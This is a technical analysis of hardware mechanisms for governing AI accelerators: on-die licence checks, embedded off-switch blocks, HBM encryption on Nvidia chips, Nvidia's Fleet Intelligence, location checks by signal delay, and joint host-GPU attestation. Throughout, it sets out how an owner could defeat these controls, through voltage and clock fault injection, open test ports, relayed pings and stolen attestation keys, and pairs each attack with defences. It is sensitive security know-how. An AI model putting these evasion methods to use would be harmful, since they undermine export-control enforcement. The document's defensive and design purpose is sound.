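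Nvidia's Hopper GPUs already have gates on the data path, adapted from a way of protecting films. Nvidia engineers explain in Communications of the ACM that earlier GPUs kept decoded video in a protected area of memory, and most circuits that read from that area could not write anywhere else. Hopper's H100 applies a similar restriction to AI work when the customer turns on confidential computing, Nvidia's name for running a job in a TEE. Firewalls on the die stop the host and other GPUs from reading the protected memory. The arithmetic circuits cannot write outside that memory, and the copying circuits must encrypt any data they write outside it.

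A designer could make those copying circuits wait for a valid licence. The arithmetic circuits would still run at full speed, but they couldn't receive new work or deliver results. The H100's existing gates would have to be changed to enforce the licence in every mode, because the machine's operator chooses whether to use confidential mode. The setting is in a rewritable memory chip, and either the host or the BMC can change it. The attestation report includes the mode, so a cloud customer can refuse to use an unprotected GPU.

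Confidential mode also conflicts with metering. Nvidia disables all the H100's performance counters in this mode, because a snooper could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A developer mode turns them back on, but Nvidia's descriptions of it differ. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) list the protections as off, whereas *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says they stay on except where the developer tools need access. To report its work in full confidential mode, a governed chip would need a separate counter that releases only coarse totals, since one number an hour reveals far less about a model than thousands of readings a second.

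A verifier can use power draw as a rough check on the count. Petrie and Aarne consider power draw difficult to falsify without physical changes. Suppose an accelerator draws 200 watts when idle and 700 watts at full speed. If it draws 650 watts for a month while its counter reports 10% of the maximum work, the verifier has reason to investigate. The mismatch would not prove cheating, because moving data also uses power. And if the power sensor is on the board, the owner can tamper with it.

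### Why the die is harder to alter than the board

A copper track on a circuit board is commonly about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and a technician can cut it or solder a wire to it. The finest wires on an advanced die are thousands of times narrower and lie under other layers of wiring in a sealed package. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect signals that stay on the chip to be much harder for attackers to modify.

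They also point out that an on-die check is harder to leave out than a separate guarantee processor, because the factory makes it with the same masks as the rest of the chip. If the factory adds a separate processor late in production, someone could divert accelerators before that step.

Specialised laboratories can edit finished chips with focused beams of ions. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, features on chips made with processes below about 7 nanometres are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to edit. A state might have better tools, so the paper also recommends placing the security circuits right beside the logic they control. An attacker who tries to cut out the security circuits then risks ruining the part of the chip they want to use.

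Nvidia's Blackwell package has two dies, so a decision made on one die could travel to the other without crossing the board. A designer who puts the check on one die must also protect the connection that carries its decision to the other. Giving each die its own check and gate would avoid relying on that connection.

On-die hardware takes a long time to reach customers and can't be added to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. The estimate rises to 3.7 to 7.9 years when it includes the time for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development. They also warn that spreading the security circuits throughout a proprietary chip would make outside audits difficult, and suggest a dedicated block with a published design instead.

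### What still crosses the edge of the package

A check that stays entirely on the die still depends on electricity and timing from outside. Digital circuits work in steps, one for each tick of the clock. Correct operation requires

*d* < *T*

where *d* is the time the slowest signal needs to settle and *T* is the time between ticks. At 2 billion ticks per second, *T* is half a nanosecond. A lower supply voltage makes transistors slower, which increases *d*, while an early clock tick shortens *T*. If *d* exceeds *T*, the circuit may store a wrong answer, such as "valid" for a forged licence. The firmware and keys are unchanged, so inspecting them later would reveal nothing.

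Several other inputs can undermine a check in different ways.

| Input | Why the check depends on it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | A brief drop can cause a wrong answer | Voltage detectors, filtering and repeated checks |
| Clock | An early tick can capture an unfinished result, and a slow clock can delay expiry | A separate clock on the die and a monitor that compares the two |
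| Reset | Resetting only the check could leave an old permission in force | Resetting the check and the gate together, with the gate closed by default |
| Test ports | Engineers use them to read and change the chip's internal state | Closing them permanently, or requiring signed permission |
| Fuse-programming voltage | Without it, the chip cannot record a used licence | Confirming that the fuse has changed before granting the allowance |

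The danger is a power supply that keeps the arithmetic circuits working but makes the check fail. Cutting the power completely does not help an owner who wants more computation, because that also stops the arithmetic circuits.

The usual test port follows a standard called JTAG. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable JTAG access in confidential mode, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show that the H100's attestation also covers the fuses that control debugging and the state of the debug interfaces. A regulator would want the same protection outside confidential mode, and would want the chip to refuse to run if the port were open, because reporting an open port does not stop anyone from using it.

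Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list countermeasures against fault injection (deliberately causing errors in a circuit) among Hopper's features, but give no details. An outside designer therefore has little basis for judging how well an H100 would withstand an owner who disturbs its power supply.

Voltage detectors have to distinguish attacks from voltage changes caused by the accelerator's normal operation. Power demand can change sharply when thousands of circuits start or stop together, and a very sensitive detector will sometimes react to this. If each accelerator in a fleet of 10,000 had one false alarm a year, the operator would see about 27 a day. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes clearing the remaining licence allowance when a detector finds an attack. After a false alarm, this would be tolerable if a new licence arrived quickly, but permanently disabling the chip would not be. Permanently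 disabling it makes more sense as a response to a physical break-in, which normal operation should not resemble.

### Repeating the check

Petrie and Aarne describe repeating an important check, either several times in a row or on several processors at once, and comparing the results. The benefit can be large. Suppose a disturbance makes one check wrongly accept a licence once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes ten seconds because the chip has to restart. (Both figures are invented.)

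| Independent checks the attacker must fool | Chance of success per attempt | Average time until success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 116 days |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 317 years |

These results hold only if the checks fail independently. Three identical processors on the same power supply may all make the same mistake during one voltage drop, and comparing their answers would then not reveal it. Running the checks at different, unpredictable times makes this less likely.

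Petrie and Aarne mention letting three processors decide by majority vote, which keeps the chip working if one is faulty, but an attacker then needs to fool only two of them. Requiring all three to approve is safer for the regulator, although one broken processor will then stop the chip. Under either rule, the design should not combine the answers into a single final on-or-off signal, because an attacker could target that signal instead of the checks.

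### What the memory would give an attacker

How much HBM matters to an attacker depends on the promise.

| Promise | What reading HBM would give | What altering HBM would give |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stops at its licence limit | Nothing useful | Nothing, if the check keeps its code and data on the die |
| The usage count is true | Nothing useful | A false count, if the chip stores the count in HBM |
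| The workload report is true | Details of the job | A job that no longer matches the report |
| The model stays secret | The weights | Possibly a program that releases the weights |

The conditions in the licence and usage rows matter because management processors have limited memory of their own, so one may keep part of the licence check in a reserved area of HBM. An attacker who can alter that area may be able to change the result of the check. The designer could make the check small enough to stay on the die, or have the die verify each piece of code it reads back from HBM.

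Workload reports are harder to protect. If the chip fingerprints a training program as it loads and an attacker changes the program in HBM afterward, the chip would sign a report about the original program while running the altered one. Repeated fingerprints would reduce this risk, but the weights change constantly during training, so they couldn't be checked against a fixed list of approved values.

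An attacker only needs to read the memory to steal a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thief would have to read the memory of all of them, but only once. Making every additional chip expensive to attack therefore protects a licence scheme much better than it protects a valuable model.

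HBM might also be a good place for a check. Petrie and Aarne report that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add computing ability to it. A processor in the memory could take snapshots of a job and repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. All leading accelerators use HBM and few companies can make it, so one design might work with several brands. But today's HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, and a processor in the memory would still need a way to stop the accelerator.

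### Whether Nvidia encrypts HBM

Hopper does not encrypt its HBM, and its arithmetic circuits work on unencrypted data, as Nvidia's engineers state in Communications of the ACM. They consider HBM safe from common physical tools such as interposers, which sit between two components and record the data passing between them. The connections between the die and the HBM are inside the package, so there is no socket or cable where someone could easily insert an interposer.

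The evidence conflicts on whether Blackwell chips encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Nvidia's B100 does, but it reports no B100 tests because no cloud company offered the chip in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026), which covers both Hopper and Blackwell, says that model weights sit unencrypted in HBM and that only access controls protect them.

Nvidia's documents support *CloakLM*. The 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes encrypted links between GPUs as a change in Blackwell but does not describe HBM encryption. It mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but the 2023 H100 paper used almost the same wording, and the H100's HBM is unencrypted. Nvidia's release notes say that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts traffic to its memory, but that product's memory chips are on the board, where an interposer is a more realistic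 threat than inside a package. Blackwell's HBM is probably unencrypted, and a designer should assume so until Nvidia clearly states otherwise.

It is unclear whether Rubin, the next generation, encrypts data in memory. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could refer to encryption or to access control alone. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes "every bus encrypted in transit", but data sent over an encrypted bus can still be stored unencrypted.

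According to *CloakLM*, the memory isn't encrypted because an accelerator reads the weights constantly and encryption would slow every access too much. The RTX PRO 6000 GPU can encrypt its memory traffic, but its memory is slower than HBM, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia could do the same for a B200 without slowing the chip too much.

Encryption alone would not protect the memory's integrity. An attacker could alter encrypted data without being able to read it, or replace it with an old encrypted copy. Nvidia adds an authentication tag to data travelling between the host and the GPU, a short value that shows whether anyone has changed the data. Its white papers do not describe such tags for data stored in HBM. Ordinary error correction catches random faults, but an attacker who can write to the memory directly could also write a matching correction code.

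To protect data left over from a previous job, Nvidia's H100 blocks access to its memory when it resets until firmware has erased the contents, as Nertney describes. This works only while the GPU controls the memory, so it may not help if someone opens the package and reaches the HBM directly.

Nvidia's white papers promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as interposers on the host's memory or on its connection to the GPU, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Neither Nvidia's protection nor Caliptra's covers the attacks that a state with its own laboratory could make on accelerators it owns. A perimeter meant to resist such a state has to enclose the whole package, including the HBM, even if the licence check never uses that memory.

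### Thousands of off-switches on one die

The off-switch design that Petrie published in September 2025 responds to a weakness in his own earlier firmware licence, which has a single check for an attacker to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches* would place thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each one would work as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
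2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. A processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the licence issuer.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each nonce.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. If the licence is valid for its nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
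7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its logic again.

The chip stops unless approval arrives, so nobody has to send an "off" signal to a smuggled accelerator that is disconnected from the internet. The host, the network and the processor that collects the nonces don't need to be trustworthy, because they can delay or destroy a licence but can't create one.

Each block controls something simple that the rest of the chip needs. One example in the paper is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If that switch stops, calculations that rely on it will fail.

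Like the nonce-based version of Petrie's firmware licence, the design needs no permanent record of used licences. An owner can't stockpile licences for use after a restart, because they won't match the new nonces. But the allowance has no expiry date, so an owner could still save it up by leaving a chip powered on but idle.

### Checking the area and the nonce

The area estimate rests on a published circuit that checks signatures with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 to cover a whole block. For 10,000 blocks,

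10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a share of transistors and only approximates a share of area. It leaves out the wiring that would carry nonces and licences across the chip, and probably also the attack detectors and spare counters that the paper recommends. Even if these additions tripled the total, it would be only 1.5%. The harder task is likely to be fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the circuits around them, and the paper acknowledges that the blocks could complicate this stage of design.

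The paper's footnote on nonces contains an error. It assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, 1 million chips and two licences per block per day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion

The footnote gives 36 trillion, which would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The mistake does not affect the design's security, because with 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, the chance that a new one matches one from any earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁶ for the corrected total and 10⁻²⁵ for the published one.

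The number of blocks affects the practical demands more. According to the paper, a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is close to the 16 kilobytes that 1,000 blocks would produce. With 10,000 blocks, a chip would send 160 kilobytes, and the issuer would have to sign about 230,000 licences per second for a million chips. Operators of data centres without an internet connection may also worry that someone could hide stolen data among the nonces, since both look random.

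A poor random-number generator is a more realistic danger than an accidental match. If interference left a generator with 20 unpredictable bits, it could produce only about a million different nonces, and old licences would soon start to match. The paper suggests combining several sources of randomness. The alternative blocks with numbered nonces avoid the problem, but they need fuses and a reliable voltage to program them.

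### What an attacker would have to defeat

An attack that is very reliable on a single block may still fail on a chip with thousands of them. The table assumes that an attacker must disable every block without damaging the logic beside it, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Success rate per block | Chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks | Chance with 10,000 blocks |
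|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

The attack would also take time. If each block took one minute, a chip with 10,000 blocks would take about a week, and a single machine would need about 190 years to unlock 10,000 chips. A hundred machines could finish in about two years, so the design slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

The table probably favours the defender too much in one respect. The paper's introduction says an attacker must defeat every block, but a later passage says the majority. Makers of large chips often switch off a few faulty units and sell the chip anyway, and an attacker might also accept a chip with some damaged parts. The blocks should therefore control functions that the whole chip needs, such as moving data between its regions.

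An attacker could also avoid the blocks altogether. In terms of cut sets,

limit broken = (enough blocks) or *K* or *F* or *U*

where *K* is the licence-signing key, *F* is a flaw or back door that the blocks share, and *U* is a useful route through the chip that no block controls. Adding more blocks makes only the first of these harder. The paper's answer to *U* is to audit the layout and make sure that several blocks control every route. For *F*, it recommends mixing different types of block, including some that do not rely on public-key cryptography.

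The paper's size estimate for one of those alternatives is too low. It gives 20 square micrometres for a circuit that runs AES, a standard encryption method, on an older 40-nanometre process. That area fits only a few dozen logic gates, and AES needs thousands. The circuit may still be small enough on a modern chip, but showing that would take a corrected estimate.

The blocks could still be vulnerable to a disturbance in their shared power supply. The paper proposes running each block's check at a random time, so that one brief disturbance would not disrupt every check, and adding detectors that clear the allowance.

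The main attacker considered in the paper is a secret project with $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, more than three times the $30,000 price assumed earlier. The paper doesn't estimate the cost of defeating the blocks on one chip, so its claim that they would withstand this attacker remains untested.

The design enforces only the licence limit. It does not encrypt HBM, sign usage reports or show where a chip is, and a licensed chip can run any job its owner chooses. The paper suggests that later versions could permit only approved workloads and keep signed records of what each block has allowed. Both additions would need more circuitry, and signed records would require storing secret keys on the chip, which the main design avoids.

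Nobody is publicly known to have built the design. In April 2026 Ansari rated embedded off-switches as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Engineers could use a test chip with a few dozen blocks to measure how large the blocks really are, how often they stop legitimate work and how they behave when the power supply is disturbed. The test chip would cost much less than a full accelerator, and the measurements would show whether the design is worth building into one.

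## Checking the host software and the management controller

The off-switch design can leave the host untrusted because the host only relays licences, which it cannot forge. Other designs rely on the host to count an accelerator's work or report the machine's location. The owner has an administrator's login, so a designer should assume that the owner controls the driver, the operating system and the management controller from the start. Taking control of them adds almost nothing to the cost per unlocked chip.

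### What the host and the BMC can reach

The driver sends work to the accelerator and collects its readings. The operating system controls whether the driver runs, and supplies the time, files and network connections that programs on the host use. The host processor can read everything in the host's memory except what a TEE shields. The BMC runs separately, so reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't remove an attacker from the BMC.

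| Component | What it can see | What it can change | If it is hostile and the die checks the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The accelerator's readings and, outside confidential mode, its jobs and data | Which commands and licences reach the accelerator | The accelerator gets no work or no licence |
| Operating system | Whatever the driver sees | Which programs run, and what time they see | The same |
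| Host processor | Host memory outside a TEE | Any result that ordinary host software computes | The same |
| BMC | Temperatures, power readings and firmware versions | Power, resets, firmware updates and some settings | The accelerator loses power or refuses the firmware |

The last column assumes that the BMC can only switch the power on or off. On some server boards, it can also send commands to the voltage regulators. An attacker with a login on the management network might be able to use those commands to disturb an accelerator's power supply without opening the server, so a seal on the case would not reveal the attack. Regulators that reject settings outside a safe range would reduce this risk, but the die would still need its own voltage detectors in case someone replaced the regulators.

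The BMC's power readings do not pass through the operating system, so they are a useful check on an outside thief or rogue employee who controls only the host. They are a much weaker check on the owner, who controls both the host and the BMC, so the analysis should treat the two as one component when the owner is the attacker.

### Carrying a message or writing it

A component can stay outside the perimeter if an attacker who fully controlled it could stop the machine from working but could not break the governance guarantee.

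Suppose a regulator asks for an accelerator's usage total, and the true answer is 8 × 10²⁰ operations. In one design, the accelerator signs its identity, the regulator's nonce and the total, and the host forwards the result. If the host changes the total to 10²⁰, the signature check fails. In another design, the accelerator gives the total to the driver, and a program on the host sends it in a report over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects the report only after it leaves the program, so the host can write 10²⁰ in the report before it is sent. Signing the report with a key stored on the host doesn't help, because the host can sign the false total.

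The same contrast applies to other promises.

| Promise | Hostile host that only carries signed messages | Hostile host that measures or decides |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stops at its licence limit | No new licence arrives, so the chip stops | The host tells the chip that its licence is valid |
| The licence expires on time | No signed time arrives, so the chip stops | The host turns back the clock |
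| The usage count is true | No count arrives | The host reports any count it likes |
| The regulator knows where the chip is | The ping gets no answer | The host names any site it likes |

For the second row, a chip without its own clock could ask the issuer for the time, using a nonce to rule out old answers. The host could still delay a genuine answer, so the chip should also use a simple on-die timer to reject answers that take too long.

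In the first two rows, an owner who blocks messages loses the use of the chip, so owners have little reason to block them. In the last two, the chip keeps running after its reports stop, so a regulator can't promise to know every chip's usage or location. It can only promise to receive a true report or know that one is missing.

Acting on missing reports is harder than noticing them. If each of 10,000 accelerators delivers its daily report 99.9% of the time, ordinary faults will cause about ten missing reports a day. A regulator that waited for three missed days before investigating would avoid many false alarms, but a smuggler could fly a server to another continent in that time. Making the next licence depend on recent reports would avoid some of this difficulty, because nobody would have to find a chip that had stopped reporting.

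### What a software agent can and cannot do

An agent here is a program on the host that monitors the machine and reports on it. An owner who wants to show that a particular job complied with a rule can run the job with the agent, which records how long the job took and which accelerators it used.

The agent can't make the owner run every job this way. The operating system controls whether the agent starts, how much processor time it gets and what it can observe. An owner can also start the server from a disk that doesn't contain the agent. If an owner installs the agent on only 900 of 1,000 servers, all 900 reports could be true while the other 100 do forbidden work. A regulator would need sales records, a register of chips or an inspection to find those servers.

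Publishing the agent's code lets the owner check that the agent doesn't collect customers' data, but it doesn't let the regulator confirm that a remote server is running that version. Host attestation could confirm this, but only for the sessions in which the owner chose to produce it.

### Fleet Intelligence as a worked case

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines statements that the accelerator signs with statements that the host supplies. Nvidia introduced the service in 2025 and announced its general release on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). An agent that the customer installs on each server streams readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

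NVIDIA describes the agent as open source and read-only, and says it collects only machine readings and state. Before the release, NVIDIA said that the software could not modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and that NVIDIA GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Fleet Intelligence therefore has no means of enforcing restrictions.

The signed part is an integrity check. Once a day by default, the agent requests the GPU's attestation and Nvidia's service returns a pass or a fail.

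Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, though it also monitors Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. The limit seems to come from the service, not the chip, because NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation command-line tool shows a sample record from a Hopper GPU. The sample contains a nonce, firmware and driver versions, a block of evidence and a certificate, but no field for location.

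The rest of the information depends on the host. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to the agent, GPU readings go through the driver and two layers of management software before reaching the agent. The agent gets its readings of the processor, memory, disks and network from the host. According to a companion guide, *Configuration*, the server's administrator can choose which kinds of data to send and how often, and can also turn attestation off. This design is normal for a monitoring product, because customers have no reason to falsify their own data.

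Site labels also come from the host. Nvidia groups servers into "compute zones", each representing a physical or cloud location. Nvidia says the agent supplies a server's zone when the server joins the service. In recent versions, nobody can assign the zone from the service's web page. A label such as "Kuala Lumpur" therefore shows only what an administrator entered.

| Information | Where it comes from | Does the accelerator sign it? | What a hostile host could do |
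|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity and firmware measurements | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Withhold them |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | The GPU, through host software | Nvidia describes no signature | Change or omit them |
| Processor, disk and network readings | The host | No | Change or omit them |
| Site label | The administrator, through the agent | Nvidia describes no signature | Name the wrong site |
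| Location, as evidence for an audit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Depends on the method |

If an owner moved a server from Malaysia to China and kept its old label, the GPU would still pass the daily integrity check, which covers firmware and settings. Nvidia might notice the reports' network address, but an owner can route traffic through a computer in another country. The documented parts of the service would therefore fail the hostile-host test for verifying location. They would do much better at verifying firmware, because a host can block the signed measurements but cannot alter them without detection.

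### The requirement of November 2026

NVIDIA announced the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026. It described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

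Nvidia made the announcement as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to answer questions in Congress about how the company's advanced chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia thus had a strong reason to announce something quickly, and it left out details that outsiders would need to evaluate the announcement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor the method of verifying location, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that it also disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. TechRadar refers to "hardware installation", but Nvidia's own documents describe a software agent.

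Making the tool compulsory addresses one of its earlier weaknesses. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the optional version unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. A neocloud that wants more chips from Nvidia now has a reason to accept the tool, but a shell company that buys through a reseller and claims to use the chips itself might not count as a neocloud.

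Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" it says it runs in its own DGX Cloud. The company hasn't said how many of the GPUs covered by Fleet Intelligence are outside the United States or how many support attestation.

Jacobs also wrote that the software could pinpoint where each GPU was operating, but the published documents do not support such a strong claim. The best clue to the actual method is a TRT World report from before the release, in which an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that the released service does this.

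### Location by signal delay

A location ping sets a maximum distance between the accelerator and the landmark server, the trusted computer that sends the ping. That distance depends on the assumed signal speed. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the accelerator within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Radio and some newer kinds of fibre carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier would use that higher speed.

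| Round trip | Maximum distance through ordinary fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply to a Singapore server rules out a location in Hainan at either signal speed, but a 20-millisecond reply doesn't. Customers near China's border need closer landmark servers. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there wouldn't rule out a location in China.

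Because network congestion can only lengthen a delay, the verifier can send many pings and use the fastest reply. An honest customer with a poor connection may still look too far away and need an inspection.

Relaying also adds delay. Suppose the accelerator is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and the owner has a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards the accelerator's messages. The extra round trip through ordinary fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds. The computer in Kuala Lumpur can't avoid this delay by signing answers itself, because it lacks the attestation key, or by collecting signed answers in advance, because it can't predict the nonces.

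Whether an owner can fake an accelerator's location depends on where the attestation key is stored. If the key is in a separate security chip on the board, the owner can leave that chip in Malaysia and ship the rest of the hardware elsewhere, without having to copy the key. Storing the key on the accelerator's die prevents this simpler method. James Petrie, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key needed for location tracking.

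The verifier must also account for the time the accelerator takes to sign. If signing took 30 milliseconds (an invented figure), a nearby accelerator might reply in 40 milliseconds. Treating all 40 as travel time through fibre would give a maximum distance of 4,000 kilometres, which is too loose to be useful. Subtracting the 30 milliseconds would reduce the maximum to 1,000 kilometres. But if the owner could make the accelerator sign in 20 milliseconds, it could be up to 2,000 kilometres away and still reply in 40. The verifier can therefore safely subtract only the shortest time in which the hardware could sign.

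Alternatively, the server could time a quick exchange of random values and have the accelerator sign a record of the exchange afterwards, so that the signing time wouldn't affect the measurement. The replies would have to depend on a secret inside the accelerator. Otherwise, a nearby computer could send them instead. Existing accelerators would probably need new firmware to do this, if their hardware allows it at all.

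If the agent on the host measures the delay and reports the result, a hostile host can make it report any delay. Having a landmark server time a reply signed by the GPU avoids this, because the host then only carries messages. The Nvidia official's description in TRT World could fit either arrangement, so a regulator should find out which one Nvidia uses before relying on the measurement in an audit.

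The cost of the servers is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The think tank's researchers also thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. A demonstration on H100 chips used existing Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator could start without building its own. It would then have to trust Google about where those servers were.

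Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute. Transformer reports that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. A GPS receiver on the board would also give the owner one more component to interfere with.

### Joining a host TEE to an accelerator

Some guarantees depend on the host as well as the accelerator. A company that runs a secret model on a rented server has to send the model through the host, which could copy it. A regulator that wants to know which dataset a developer used has to trust the software that fed the data to the accelerator. Confidential computing is meant to solve both problems by running the software that handles the model or data in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host and connecting the TEE to the accelerator's own protected mode.

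Intel describes a version for its processors and Nvidia's GPUs. In outline, a session works like this:

1. The host processor starts a confidential virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs running inside a TEE.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and open an encrypted channel.
3. Software in the virtual machine collects the GPU's evidence, along with separate evidence from the host processor about the virtual machine.
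4. Intel's service checks the host's evidence, and Nvidia's service checks the GPU's.
5. If both checks pass, the customer releases the key that decrypts the model.

The customer needs evidence about both the GPU and the host. NVIDIA explains that its tools can attest a GPU without a confidential virtual machine. A valid GPU report therefore doesn't by itself show that anything protects the host.

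The joint claim is that only this virtual machine and this GPU can read the model. Let *H* be control of the host processor's attestation key, *G* control of the GPU's attestation key, and *B* a flaw in the way the two sets of evidence are tied together. Then

secrecy broken = *H* or *G* or *B*

Each is a minimal cut set by itself. With *H*, an attacker can run an ordinary program and sign a statement that it is a confidential virtual machine. The program opens a channel to a genuine GPU and collects genuine evidence from it. Both checks pass, so the customer sends the decryption key to the attacker's program. The GPU works correctly throughout, because none of the five steps requires it to check the host.

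*G* works in the other direction, letting a false GPU receive data from a genuine virtual machine. To prevent *B*, the host's signed evidence should include a fingerprint of the GPU's identity and of the keys for the channel between them. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to present a genuine virtual machine on one server with evidence from a GPU in another.

Joining two devices thus gives an attacker more ways to defeat the joint claim. If an attacker had a hypothetical 5% chance of defeating the host's attestation and an independent 5% chance of defeating the GPU's, the joint claim would have a 9.75% chance of failing, even if the software linking the two were perfect.

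The host is probably the easier target for an owner with tools, because its memory usually sits outside the processor's package. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory could defeat the attestation of Intel and AMD TEEs, and both companies responded that their products' protections don't cover such attacks. Nvidia can't by itself keep its promise about interposers on the host's memory, because protecting that memory depends on the processor's maker.

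A licence check on the accelerator's die doesn't need host attestation, so a stolen host key won't extend the licence. Workload reports are much more exposed, because software in the confidential virtual machine may be the only component that has access to the training program and dataset before they reach the accelerator. An owner with the host's attestation key could sign a convincing record of a run that never happened. A regulator could compare the record with a usage count signed by the accelerator, but the count would reveal only a difference in the amount of work, so an owner who trained a forbidden model with the same amount of computation would pass.

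To make workload reports reliable against such an owner, a designer would have to bring the host processor and its memory inside the perimeter. Enclosing the whole server instead of just the accelerator would do this, but technicians could not easily replace a failed memory module. At a known site, cameras and seals on the server might be enough to deter a covert attacker, and would leave the machine easier to repair.

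## Checking the links between accelerators

The links between accelerators matter when a rule covers several of them at once. An accelerator that checks its own licence can enforce it without a network connection. But each chip in a large training run does ordinary matrix multiplication, as Petrie and Aarne point out, so its own counter can't show whether it is working alone or with 10,000 others.

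| Promise | What an owner could gain by interfering with the links |
|---|---|
| This chip stops at its licence limit | Nothing useful |
| No more than 64 accelerators work together | A larger cluster, by joining two through an undeclared cable |
| This model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations | A lower total, by passing off other chips' results as training data |
| These machines, and no others, did the job | Extra work from a machine that uses a member's name |
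| The model stays secret | A copy of the weights as they cross a cable |

### The flexHEG design

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) design that would put each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-responsive enclosure, together with a small separate computer that later papers call the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the interlock, which the guarantee processor controls.

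When a message arrives from another accelerator, the interlock decrypts it, confirms which device sent it, and holds it in a buffer. The guarantee processor reads the buffer, applies the rule, and either releases the data to the accelerator or withholds it. Outgoing data takes the reverse route, and the interlock encrypts it so that only approved recipients can read it.

With this arrangement, the guarantee processor doesn't have to trust the accelerator. Ideally the guarantee processor would also read the accelerator's instructions, memory and usage counts, but the interim report warns that these readings might be false if the chip is secret or very complicated. The guarantee processor can always rely on its own clock and the traffic that passes through the interlock.

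Every byte would pass through the guarantee processor, which Ansari calls a single point of failure. Ansari also says the published literature does not yet cover how much this would slow the chip. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use, so it does not answer that question. They estimate that a third party could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million and deploy it within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing machines.

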